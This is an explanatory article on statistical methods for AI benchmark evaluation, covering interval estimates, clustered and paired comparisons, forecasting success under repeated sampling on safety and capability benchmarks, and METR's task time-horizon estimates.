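If a model answers 49 of 50 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 50), or 2.0 points, so the 95% normal interval runs from 94.1% to 101.9%. Cutting the interval off at 100% would remove the impossible values, but the lower end would still be too high. A model with a true rate of 90% would get at least 49 of 50 right about 3% of the time. That is above the 2.5% cutoff for each end of a 95% interval, so a true rate of 90% can't quite be ruled out.

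| Method | Success rate after 49 of 50 correct | Failure rate after 0 failures in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.1% to 101.9% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 89.5% to 99.6% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Exact, two-sided | 89.4% to 99.9% | 0% to 3.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 89.6% to 99.5% | 0.03% to 3.6% |

The three alternatives differ from each other by less than half a point, so choosing among them matters much less than dropping the normal interval. Bowyer and colleagues also found both of its faults in real data, with normal intervals that extended past 100% or shrank to zero width on a 20-question tool-use test and on the 15 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition.

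Miller and Bowyer et al. disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller's advice is for tests with many questions, and Bowyer et al. accept the formula for tests with thousands. Bowyer et al. deliberately give no exact cut-off, because the number of items needed varies too much from case to case. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers the normal approximation adequate above 100 items.

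### No failures in 100 trials

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 100 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. The observed failure rate is 0% and its standard error is √(0 × 1 / 100) = 0. The normal interval therefore has zero width, which, taken literally, would mean the evaluator is certain that the model never fails.

If each request independently produces a failure with probability p, the probability of no failures in 100 requests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%, which is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The two-sided figure in the table is higher because it allows only 2.5% for error on that side. For n requests without a failure, the one-sided bound is roughly 3/n.

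A failure rate of 3% would mean 30,000 failures in a million such requests. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a developer needs 2,995 trials without a failure. Claiming a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. A model that fails 1% of the time, ten times the 1-in-1,000 limit, still has a 37% chance of showing no failures in 100 trials. The zero-width interval would then wrongly imply that the model never fails.

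The normal interval remains unreliable even with many items if failures are rare enough. With a true failure rate of 1% and 100 trials, it contains the true rate only 63% of the time, mostly because of runs with no failures. Coverage is also 63% with a failure rate of 0.1% and 1,000 trials. The 92.5% coverage that Bowyer and colleagues found is an average over success rates from 0 to 1, most of which are far from either end. A few hundred items may therefore be enough for a capability score near 60% but far too few for a safety test where failures are rare.

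The alternatives also make assumptions. When the data contain no failures, a Bayesian interval depends noticeably on the prior. After 100 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2.9% under the uniform prior and about 1.9% under another common prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1.

The exact bound needs no prior, but it assumes independent trials. If the 100 requests are ten rewordings each of ten basic requests, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a request, the evaluator has only ten independent trials and the bound rises to 26%. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test, so it does not cover a user who keeps searching for a wording that works.

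### Items that rise and fall together

Dependence between items also widens the error bars on ordinary scores. Questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, so the second adds less information than the first. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this by adding the products of deviations for pairs of questions in the same cluster:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

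where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j that share a cluster. If questions within a cluster are unrelated, the products cancel on average and SE is close to SE₀. If they are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as one observation.

Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one on a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 1.10 times on a reading test with only three or four questions per passage.

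The clustered formula still relies on the central limit theorem, applied to clusters, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gave too little coverage in small tests. In their simulations, each cluster had its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Only a Bayesian model with the same structure reached the right coverage at every sample size, but it had an advantage because the simulated data came from the family of distributions it assumed. Its coverage stayed good when Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with other distributions of the overall success rate. The clusters' success rates were still beta-distributed in those simulations, so it is still an open question how well the method works when they follow another distribution.

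Evaluators can only adjust for clusters they know about. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) found that results on different prompts in major benchmarks were correlated, partly because the prompts had similar meanings and partly because models shared failure points. Accounting for these correlations changed some model rankings. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini) found that rankings varied substantially between MMLU subjects. An interval that treats all MMLU questions as draws from one pool does not show how the ranking would change with a different mix of subjects.

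Repeated answers to the same question form a cluster too, so Miller recommends averaging them into one score per question before calculating the standard error. Averaging reduces the randomness of individual answers but leaves the variation in difficulty between questions. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, unlimited reruns would remove two thirds of the variance. They would help less in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, the study of 99 real coding problems described earlier, where differences between problems accounted for a median of 74% of the variance under the more detailed of two prompts. Unlimited reruns would cut that variance by about a quarter and narrow the error bar by only about 14%.

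Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, just to reduce noise. In a true/false test with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero turns every rate below one half into 0 and every rate above it into 1. This triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging over reruns cannot reduce that variance.

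### More variation than coin flips

The models so far treat repeated attempts at one item as coin flips with a fixed probability. Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, tested this on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. They replaced the binomial distribution of successes in the Rasch model of ability and difficulty with a beta-binomial, which adds one parameter, κ, for overdispersion. This markedly improved the fit on both benchmarks. The rankings of agents hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but the standard approaches substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

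Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, applied the same kind of model to a different task and reported how much the fit improved. The authors, who include Buran and Čadek, work for or with AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. They had ten small language models search for 95 known vulnerabilities, four times each, with and without a background briefing. In n passes, the expected number of detections is np, where p follows the Rasch formula with the scanner's strength as its ability, and the variance is

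np(1 − p) · (κ + n)/(κ + 1).

As κ grows, the last factor approaches 1 and the model becomes binomial. With κ = 2 and four passes, the factor is 2. An evaluator who assumed binomial variation would then make the error bar too narrow by a factor of √2, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true average about 83% of the time.

Simecek and colleagues compared the fits by expected log predictive density, the sum of the log probabilities a model assigns to results left out of the fit. The beta-binomial scored 155 units higher than the binomial, with a standard error of 21. Averaged over the 1,900 combinations of scanner, briefing condition and vulnerability, the beta-binomial assigned about 8% more probability to each result. That gain is modest, but the total difference is strong evidence of overdispersion.

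The cause of the extra variation is less clear. Runs may affect each other, for instance through a shared technical fault. A scanner may also be unusually good at one particular vulnerability, which a model with a single strength per scanner cannot represent. A beta-binomial accommodates both. Allowing vulnerabilities to differ in how sharply they separate strong scanners from weak ones improved the binomial model by 45 units but did not improve the beta-binomial. This suggests that the second cause plays a part, so κ may partly reflect misfit in the predicted success rates rather than noise between runs.

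Either way, it makes sense that the rankings barely moved. In a Rasch model with complete data, agents with higher average scores always get higher ability estimates. Changing the assumed spread around each prediction mainly changes the width of the intervals.

A ranking that is stable across two statistical models of the same data can still change with new data. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four language models on 200 questions, resampling one run per question 10,000 times. In 29.3% of these simulated single-run evaluations, the ranking differed from the one based on all runs. The scores from all runs were 81.5%, 79.6%, 73.7% and 72.2%, so two pairs of models were less than two points apart. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that on several agent benchmarks the 95% interval for the variance between models includes zero, and interprets this as consistent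 with no real differences. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a variance cannot be negative, and with few models its interval can easily reach zero even when the models differ.

### Telling two models apart

Readers often take overlapping error bars to mean that two scores are indistinguishable. This is too strict even for independent tests. If both scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the gap exceeds 3.92 standard errors, but a test of the difference is already significant at 1.96 × √2, or 2.77. When both models answer the same questions, the overlap is more misleading still, because the variance of the difference is

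Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If both models tend to pass the easy items and fail the hard ones, the covariance is positive, and the difference between their average scores is more precise than an estimate from their separate error bars would indicate. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular tests.

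In a made-up example, model A solves 350 of 500 items (70%) and model B solves 330 (66%). Their 95% intervals overlap heavily, at 66.0% to 74.0% for A and 61.8% to 70.2% for B. The difference is 4 points, with a standard error of 2.9 if we treat the scores as independent, so chance could easily produce a difference this large. Now suppose the item results are as follows:

| | B correct | B wrong | Total |
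|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| A wrong | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 330 | 170 | 500 |

The correlation is 0.64, within Anthropic's range. On each item, the difference between the models' scores is 1, 0 or −1. It is nonzero on 80 items, so its variance is 80/500 − 0.04² = 0.158, and the standard error of the average difference is √(0.158/500), or 1.8 points. The 95% interval for A's lead is 0.5 to 7.5 points, which excludes zero. A test that doesn't use a normal approximation supports the same conclusion. If the models were equally good, each of the 80 items on which they disagree would be as likely to favour A as B, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur about 3% of the time.

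Clustering can increase the standard error of the difference between two models' scores, while pairing can reduce it. In Miller's fictional example, one model leads another by 2.7 points on the translated mathematics problems. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gives each score a standard error of 0.9 points, which makes the lead look significant. Accounting for both clustering and pairing gives the difference a standard error of 1.7 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

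Reruns are much more useful for a paired comparison than for a single score. Pairing cancels most of the variation in difficulty, so more of the remaining variation comes from randomness in individual answers, which reruns reduce. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two typical models must differ by about 12 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same model on SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish them. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and it rose to 3.5 when each item's results were also averaged over five successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model).

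Comparing many models raises the risk of false findings, since about one in twenty comparisons between equally good models will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for significance tests, corrected for this when reanalysing a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

In small tests the paired normal interval also contains the true difference less often than it should, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version that accounts for the correlation between the two models. But a few disagreements provide little evidence, whatever the method. If two equally good models disagree on only five items, one of them will win all five about 6% of the time.

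## Success rates under repeated attempts

A user whose request fails can send it again, and software can send it thousands of times. Retries raise the chance of at least one success. On a coding or mathematics benchmark, success means a correct answer, but in a safety test it means that the model complied with a harmful request, so retries increase the risk. Evaluators can rarely make thousands of attempts per item, so they make ten or a hundred and extrapolate to larger numbers.

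If each attempt at an item succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Pass@N is the average of this chance over a benchmark's items, so it depends on how p varies between items as well as on the average p. If every item has a success rate of 1%, a thousand attempts will solve practically all of them. If 1% of items always succeed and the rest never do, the average success rate is also 1%, but pass@N stays at 1% however many attempts are made.

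### The beta extrapolation

Suppose that per-item success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The expected share of items still unsolved after N attempts is

E[(1 − p)^N] = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) dp / B(α, β) = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β).

The factor (1 − p)^N only raises the exponent of 1 − p, so the integral is another beta function and the success rate after N attempts is 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β). When N is much larger than β, the unsolved share is close to [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α). Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers.

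The exponent α comes from the very hard items. After N attempts, most items with a per-attempt success probability p well above 1/N have had at least one success, and most with p well below 1/N have had none. The beta density is proportional to p^(α−1) near zero, so the share of items with p below 1/N is proportional to N^(−α) when N is large. When α is small, many items are nearly impossible, and the share with no success falls slowly as N grows.

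Beta(1, 99) and Beta(0.1, 9.9) both have a mean of 1%, but their forecasts soon diverge:

| Attempts per item | Every item at 1% | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 50.3% | 21.7% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91.0% | 37.3% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.0% | 50.2% |

About 9% of items have a success rate below 1 in 1,000 under Beta(1, 99), compared with about 66% under Beta(0.1, 9.9). The median rate under Beta(0.1, 9.9) is about 1 in 16,000, and a few much easier items bring the mean up to 1%. Halving the unsolved share takes about twice as many attempts when α is 1 and about 1,000 times as many when α is 0.1. Reaching a 90% success rate takes 891 attempts per item under Beta(1, 99) and roughly 95 billion under Beta(0.1, 9.9).

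Beta(1, 99) and Beta(0.1, 9.9) are hard to distinguish with ten attempts per item. In a benchmark of 159 items, the evaluator should expect about 15 items with at least one success under the first distribution and 11 under the second. About one item would be solved more than once under the first and three under the second. Chance alone could easily produce differences of that size. With 100 attempts per item, the expected numbers of items solved at least once are 80 and 35, which makes the distributions easy to distinguish.

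### Items that can never succeed

Every beta forecast approaches 100% eventually, because a beta distribution has no items with a success rate of exactly zero. Real benchmarks may have some, such as a problem with a faulty answer key or a request that a filter always blocks. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe an extension in which a share π of items can never succeed and the rest follow a beta distribution. The success rate after N attempts becomes

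(1 − π) · [1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)],

which can never exceed 1 − π.

For example, suppose half the items are impossible and the other half follow Beta(1, 49). The mean success rate is again 1%. An evaluator who doesn't know about the impossible items might fit a single beta distribution with the correct mean and variance, which is about Beta(0.33, 32.6). Its forecast is perfect at ten attempts and far too high at 1,000:

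| Attempts per item | True success rate | Single-beta forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 33.6% | 37.1% |
| 1,000 | 47.7% | 68.0% |
| 10,000 | 49.8% | 84.9% |

More items would not fully solve this problem. The probability of k successes in n attempts is the average over items of C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), a polynomial of degree n in an item's success rate p. Even infinitely many items with n attempts each would therefore determine only the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ. The success rate after N attempts depends on the averages up to p^N, so when N is larger than n, the missing averages come from the fitted family. An item with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99% chance of failing all of its first 100 attempts, as an impossible item would. It has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts.

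### Why averages follow power laws

Earlier studies of repeated sampling found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls roughly as a power law, a·N^(−b), where N is the number of attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) call this surprising because, on any single item with success probability p per attempt, the probability that all N attempts fail, (1 − p)^N, falls exponentially. They reanalysed two of the earlier data sets. One has 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems by Pythia models, a family of small open language models. The other has up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Individual items did improve exponentially in both data sets.

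The power law comes from averaging over items of very different difficulty. If the density of success rates near zero is C·p^(b−1), then for large N the unsolved share is approximately

∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−Np) dp = C · Γ(b) · N^(−b).

When few items remain unsolved, their share nearly equals the negative logarithm of the success rate, so both follow the same power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent b requires a density of this form near zero. The beta distribution is the special case with b = α, but any distribution that behaves the same way near zero gives the same exponent, whatever its shape elsewhere.

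The fitted exponents ranged from 0.19 to 0.37 for the Pythia models and from 0.26 to 0.49 for harmful requests. For the largest Pythia model, the fitted success rate rises from 1.6% with one attempt to 87% with 10,000. For the smallest, it rises from 0.03% to 26%. The theorem describes the limit in which few items remain unsolved. The smallest model is far from that limit, so its fitted exponent may not hold for more attempts.

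Llama 3 8B's success rate rose faster than a power law would allow. Every harmful request had succeeded within the budget of attempts, so there was no group of extremely hard items to slow the average. No finite benchmark can follow a power law forever. Once the number of attempts N is well above 1/p, where p is the per-attempt success rate of the hardest item that can succeed, the failure rate falls exponentially, either to zero or to the share of impossible items. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers choose items with a wide spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns.

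To forecast the exponent, they fitted a three-parameter distribution to the per-item success rates. The paper calls it a scaled beta distribution in some places and a scaled Kumaraswamy distribution, which is similar, in others. The third parameter caps the success rate, because many of the models had rates no higher than 1% or 10% on any item. Items with no successes in n attempts have an unknown rate below 1/n, so the method groups success rates into bins and fits the number of items in each bin.

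The baseline method fitted a straight line to the logarithm of N and the logarithm of the negative log success rate. On synthetic data with a known exponent, the distributional method's relative error was about a tenth of the baseline's. It also did well when the synthetic data came from a different family of distributions. The evidence from real data is weaker, because the two methods were compared using all the attempts. They gave similar exponents, but this does not test a forecast. The agreement was looser for harmful requests, probably because the original researchers had stopped sampling each request after its first success.

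### Predicting success at many attempts

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested forecasts on real attempts. Their paper shares several authors with the earlier one and criticises that paper's method. They used 100 to 200 problems from each of three benchmarks: Code Contests (programming), MATH (mathematics) and AdvBench (harmful requests). The ground truth was 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. In their main comparison, they gave each method 10,000 attempts in total, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem, and tested its predictions for up to 1,000 attempts per problem.

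Their method fits a two-parameter beta distribution by maximizing the beta-binomial likelihood of the success counts. This is the same model used earlier for overdispersed scores, and it needs no binning to handle items with no successes. Its forecasts were the closest to the ground truth across models and benchmarks. The straight-line regression did worst and often predicted success rates above 100%. The binned method of Schaeffer and colleagues consistently underestimated success at large N, which Kazdan and colleagues attribute to the unequal widths of the bins. They also found that adding a parameter for the maximum success rate did not improve predictions. This makes sense because the maximum has little effect on the density near zero, and a beta distribution with a large β already keeps nearly all success rates low.

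The regression treats the estimated success rates at different N as independent and equally noisy, although they all come from the same attempts and some are much noisier than others. It also assumes that the power law already holds at small N. If the unsolved share is the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small one that shrinks slowly, a line fitted to the first few attempts follows the large term, even though the small one dominates at large N.

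Kazdan and colleagues also changed how they divided their budget of attempts among items. Each new attempt goes to the item with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the item with the fewest attempts. For a simple estimator, they prove that the ideal number of attempts on an item is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2N−1)), where p is the item's success rate and N is the number of attempts being forecast. This peaks at p = 1/(2N), so when forecasting 1,000 attempts, items with success rates near 1 in 2,000 should get the most attempts. In simulations, the new allocation helped most when a benchmark had many easy items and a few very hard ones. On the real benchmarks, they could not separate its contribution from that of the beta-binomial fit.

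Impossible items would be a problem for this rule because they would receive all remaining attempts once every other item had at least one success. The paper's convergence proof assumes that every item has a success rate strictly between 0 and 1. Even under that assumption, the proof shows only that the fit converges to the best available beta distribution. If the true success rates do not follow a beta distribution, the forecast can stay wrong however many attempts the evaluator adds. The ground truth has 10,000 attempts per item, so Kazdan and colleagues could not measure success rates below about 1 in 10,000. Their results therefore do not establish that the method works for the millions of attempts a widely used model might face.

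### Estimating risk from a hundred attempts

Feng and colleagues applied the same beta-binomial fit to the 159 HarmBench requests. They tested twelve configurations, each combining a prompting method, a model and an automatic judge (a classifier that labels responses as harmful or not). They had 10,000 attempts per request in each configuration, so they could compare forecasts for 1,000 attempts with the actual success rates.

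Their preferred forecast takes only the exponent from the fitted beta distribution. If S is the observed success rate after n attempts, the forecast for N attempts is

1 − (1 − S) · (n/N)^α.

Starting the forecast from the observed rate removes the effect of errors in β and corrects part of any misfit. For example, if 30% of items are unsolved after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, the forecast is that 30% × 0.1^0.5, or 9.5%, will be unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

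From 100 attempts per request, this method's forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The baseline is very weak because it inserts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a forecast of zero for any N, while a request with even one success gets an estimated rate of at least 1%, which makes success by the thousandth attempt almost certain. The baseline therefore predicts that no further requests will succeed after the first 100 attempts, so its 12-point error mostly measures how much the success rate rose between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

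An average error of 1.66 points is small for a tenfold extrapolation, but the forecasts usually understated the risk. They were too low in nine configurations, too high in two and exact in one. The largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the actual rate was 88.6%. In that configuration, the share of requests without a success fell about threefold between 100 and 1,000 attempts, compared with a forecast of about twofold. The fitted beta distribution had put too many requests at success probabilities close to zero, the opposite of the error in the example with impossible items.

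Errors in percentage points also look small when success rates are close to 100%. In another configuration, the forecast success rate was 96.4% and the actual rate was 98.7%. The model was therefore forecast to resist every attempt on 3.6% of requests, almost three times the actual 1.3%. This error matters to a developer who wants to know whether the model reliably blocks any requests.

The choice of judge can matter more than the forecast error. For one method and model, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. Judges' false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, since one is enough to count a request as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses, independently of one another, 63% of requests will have at least one false alarm after 1,000 attempts.

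Feng and colleagues also inverted the formula to estimate how many attempts would bring the success rate to 95%. Using data from 200 attempts per request, they estimated 466, 382 and 197 attempts for three configurations, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These extrapolations are short, and the last estimate is below the 200 attempts already made. Longer extrapolations would be much less certain, because the formula raises the unsolved share to the power 1/α. For the smallest exponent they fitted, 0.15, a 10% error in the unsolved share changes the required number of attempts by a factor of almost two.

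All these forecasts assume that p stays fixed from one attempt to the next. A person who learns from failed attempts can raise p, and the formula would then underestimate the risk. The forecasts also cover only further attempts at the same items, not responses to new queries.

### Checking the fit before extrapolating

Feng and colleagues tested whether their success counts were consistent with a beta-binomial distribution, using a chi-squared test and a comparison with data simulated from the fitted model. Nine of the twelve configurations passed, one was marginal and two failed. They suggest that success rates in the poorly fitting configurations may be bimodal, with too many items near 0 or 1. A single beta distribution also cannot fit a separate group of items at exactly zero. The average forecast error was 1.2 points in the nine configurations that passed and 2.9 in the other three.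 This suggests that the tests help identify configurations with less accurate forecasts, but only three did not pass, and one that passed had an error of 3.2 points.

It helps to check the fit at the lowest success counts separately, because an overall test also depends on the easy items, which hardly affect the forecast. In a beta-binomial, the expected number of items with exactly one success is nα/(n − 1 + β) times the number with none, which is close to α when n is much larger than β. If 60 items have no successes after 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.3, about 18 items should have exactly one success. If only five do, the 60 probably include many items that are impossible or much harder than the model implies.

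An evaluator can check the forecast directly with a backtest, by fitting the model to the first ten attempts at each item, forecasting the success rate after 100, and comparing the forecast with the data. Repeating this with different random selections of ten attempts reduces the noise. The backtest should extrapolate by at least as large a factor as the real forecast, because accuracy from 10 to 100 attempts is weak evidence of accuracy from 100 to 100,000. In the example where half the items are impossible, the single-beta forecast was only 3.5 percentage points too high at 100 attempts but 20 points too high at 1,000. With 159 items, chance alone gives the observed success rate a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, so a backtest at 100 attempts would often miss the problem.

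Refitting the model as attempts accumulate also helps check the fit. If success rates follow a beta distribution, the estimates of α from 10, 30 and 100 attempts should agree within their standard errors. A steady fall in α suggests that the unsolved items are harder than the model predicts, while a steady rise suggests that the fitted distribution has too many items with success rates near zero.

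The most direct check of the fitted model is to make many more attempts at a random sample of the unsolved items. Under the model, an item with no successes in n attempts has a probability of about 1 − (n/N)^α of being solved by attempt N. With α = 0.3, about half the items that failed 100 times should be solved by the thousandth attempt. Testing 20 of them takes 18,000 more attempts, and about ten should be solved. If the model were right, two or fewer would be solved in about one in 5,000 such tests.

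This check conflicts with the most efficient way to estimate α. In calculations for one beta distribution and 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues found that about ten attempts on each of 1,000 items gave the most precise estimate. But that result assumes the beta family is correct, and ten attempts per item reveal very little about success rates below 1 in 100. An evaluator can instead use most of the attempts on a first pass, with only a few per item, and the rest on items that remain unsolved. If models with and without impossible items still fit about equally well, the evaluator should report both forecasts. In the example above, they would be about 48% and 68% after 1,000 attempts.

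## Task length and success: METR's time horizons

An AI agent's chance of finishing a task depends strongly on how long the task is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarizes this relationship in one number per model, the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon refers to the person's working time, not to how long the model can work alone, and agents usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* plots each model's horizon against its release date. Each horizon comes from a fitted curve, and for the strongest models much of that curve now lies beyond the longest tasks in the test.

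### The logistic model

The test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, from about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest takes a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. METR paid skilled people to do timed attempts at most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without a valid measured time. Each AI model attempts each task about six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

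In March 2026 METR published a research note on how its modelling choices affect the results. Its standard model gives the probability of success on a task of human length t as

L(β(ln h − ln t)),

where L is the logistic function, h is the AI model's 50% horizon and β is a slope. Put differently, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. With β = 0.6, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds by about a third. The formula resembles the item-response model described earlier, with log task length as the difficulty, but here each AI model has its own slope and the tasks do not.

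Setting the odds to p/(1 − p) and solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t_p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is therefore h · (1/4)^(1/β). The same two parameters determine the whole curve, so this is not a separate measurement. METR points out in a January 2026 post on the method's limits that, as a result, doing better on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

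METR chooses h and β to maximize a weighted log-likelihood. Each task has a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The confidence intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples families, then tasks within families, then attempts within tasks, and refits the curve each time.

The likelihood treats repeated attempts at a task as independent, but they are not. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that, under the fitted model, an AI model should pass all or fail all of its attempts at a task in about 60% of cases, but the actual share was 83%. GPT-5, for instance, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's bootstrap largely accounts for this dependence by resampling whole task families and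 tasks.

### How easy tasks change the estimate for hard ones

METR's note focuses on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, at about 12 hours. In one experiment, METR changed all of the model's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

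This happens because likelihood heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 50% lowers the log-likelihood by 0.7, but a failure at a predicted rate of 99.9% lowers it by 6.9. If a model passes only 90% of attempts at tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%, the average penalty per attempt is about 0.7, as large as if the curve had predicted 50%. A steep logistic curve predicts success rates near 100% on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them, so maximizing the likelihood produces a shallower slope.

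A shallower slope also raises predicted success on long tasks. The horizons before and after METR's experiment imply slopes of roughly 0.6 and 0.9. The two curves cross at about 5 hours, at a success rate of a little over 60%. Beyond that, the shallow curve falls more slowly, reaching 50% at 12 hours instead of 9. At 30 hours it predicts 37% success, compared with 25% for the steep curve. Results on longer tasks could correct the slope, but the suite has few tasks of around 30 hours and none longer. Among the models METR checked, the change substantially reduced the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

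An error that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 had a similar effect. The fitting code maximized C times the log-likelihood minus β², with C = 10, instead of the log-likelihood alone. The extra regularization term pulls every slope towards zero. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models, for the reason just given. It tended to lower those of weak models, because their results are mostly on tasks beyond their horizon, and a flatter curve fitted to such results reaches 50% at a shorter length. Correcting the error reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons, especially those of older models. The term is still in the code, but with C = 100,000 it has no practical effect.

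### Eleven other ways to fit the data

METR then tried eleven alternatives to its standard fit. The simplest keeps the logistic curve but gives all AI models the same slope. Another multiplies the predicted success rate by 0.995, so that the predicted failure rate is at least 0.5% even on the easiest task and a careless failure lowers the likelihood less. A third keeps this ceiling and adds beta-binomial variation, as in the earlier sections, to allow for attempts at the same task succeeding or failing together.

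Two alternatives change the shape of the curve. One uses the Cauchy distribution's cumulative curve, 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, which approaches 0% and 100% very slowly and so allows for failures on easy tasks. The other uses a Weibull curve from survival analysis, with a failed task treated as a death. METR also fitted the logistic and Cauchy curves by least squares instead of likelihood, which limits the penalty for any one failure.

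The remaining four, which do not fix a formula for the whole curve, are a local regression (LOESS), a spline that can only fall as tasks get longer, a stepwise method with the same restriction, and a moving average over tasks within a factor of two in length.

For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave a 50% horizon up to 35% lower than the standard fit did, and many gave an 80% horizon up to 100% higher. Estimates for other models generally varied less.

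METR compared the methods on unseen data by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family. The logistic curve with a common slope did best on both squared error and log-likelihood. METR had also tried pulling each slope part of the way towards the average, and predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger. With so few tasks, estimating a separate slope for each AI model apparently adds more noise than information. LOESS, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions predicted about equally well, so held-out accuracy gives little reason to choose between them.

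Nguyen and Fithian also found that a common slope beat METR's standard fit, on eleven of twelve measures of held-out accuracy, using 26 AI models and all 228 tasks. They improved on the common-slope model by replacing the straight-line relationship between log task length and difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all AI models. A more elaborate version also gave each task its own difficulty.

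Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in this range were hardly more difficult for AI models. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat section mainly affects the estimates for GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The three fits are nearly the same for the strongest models.

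### The tasks matter more than the curve

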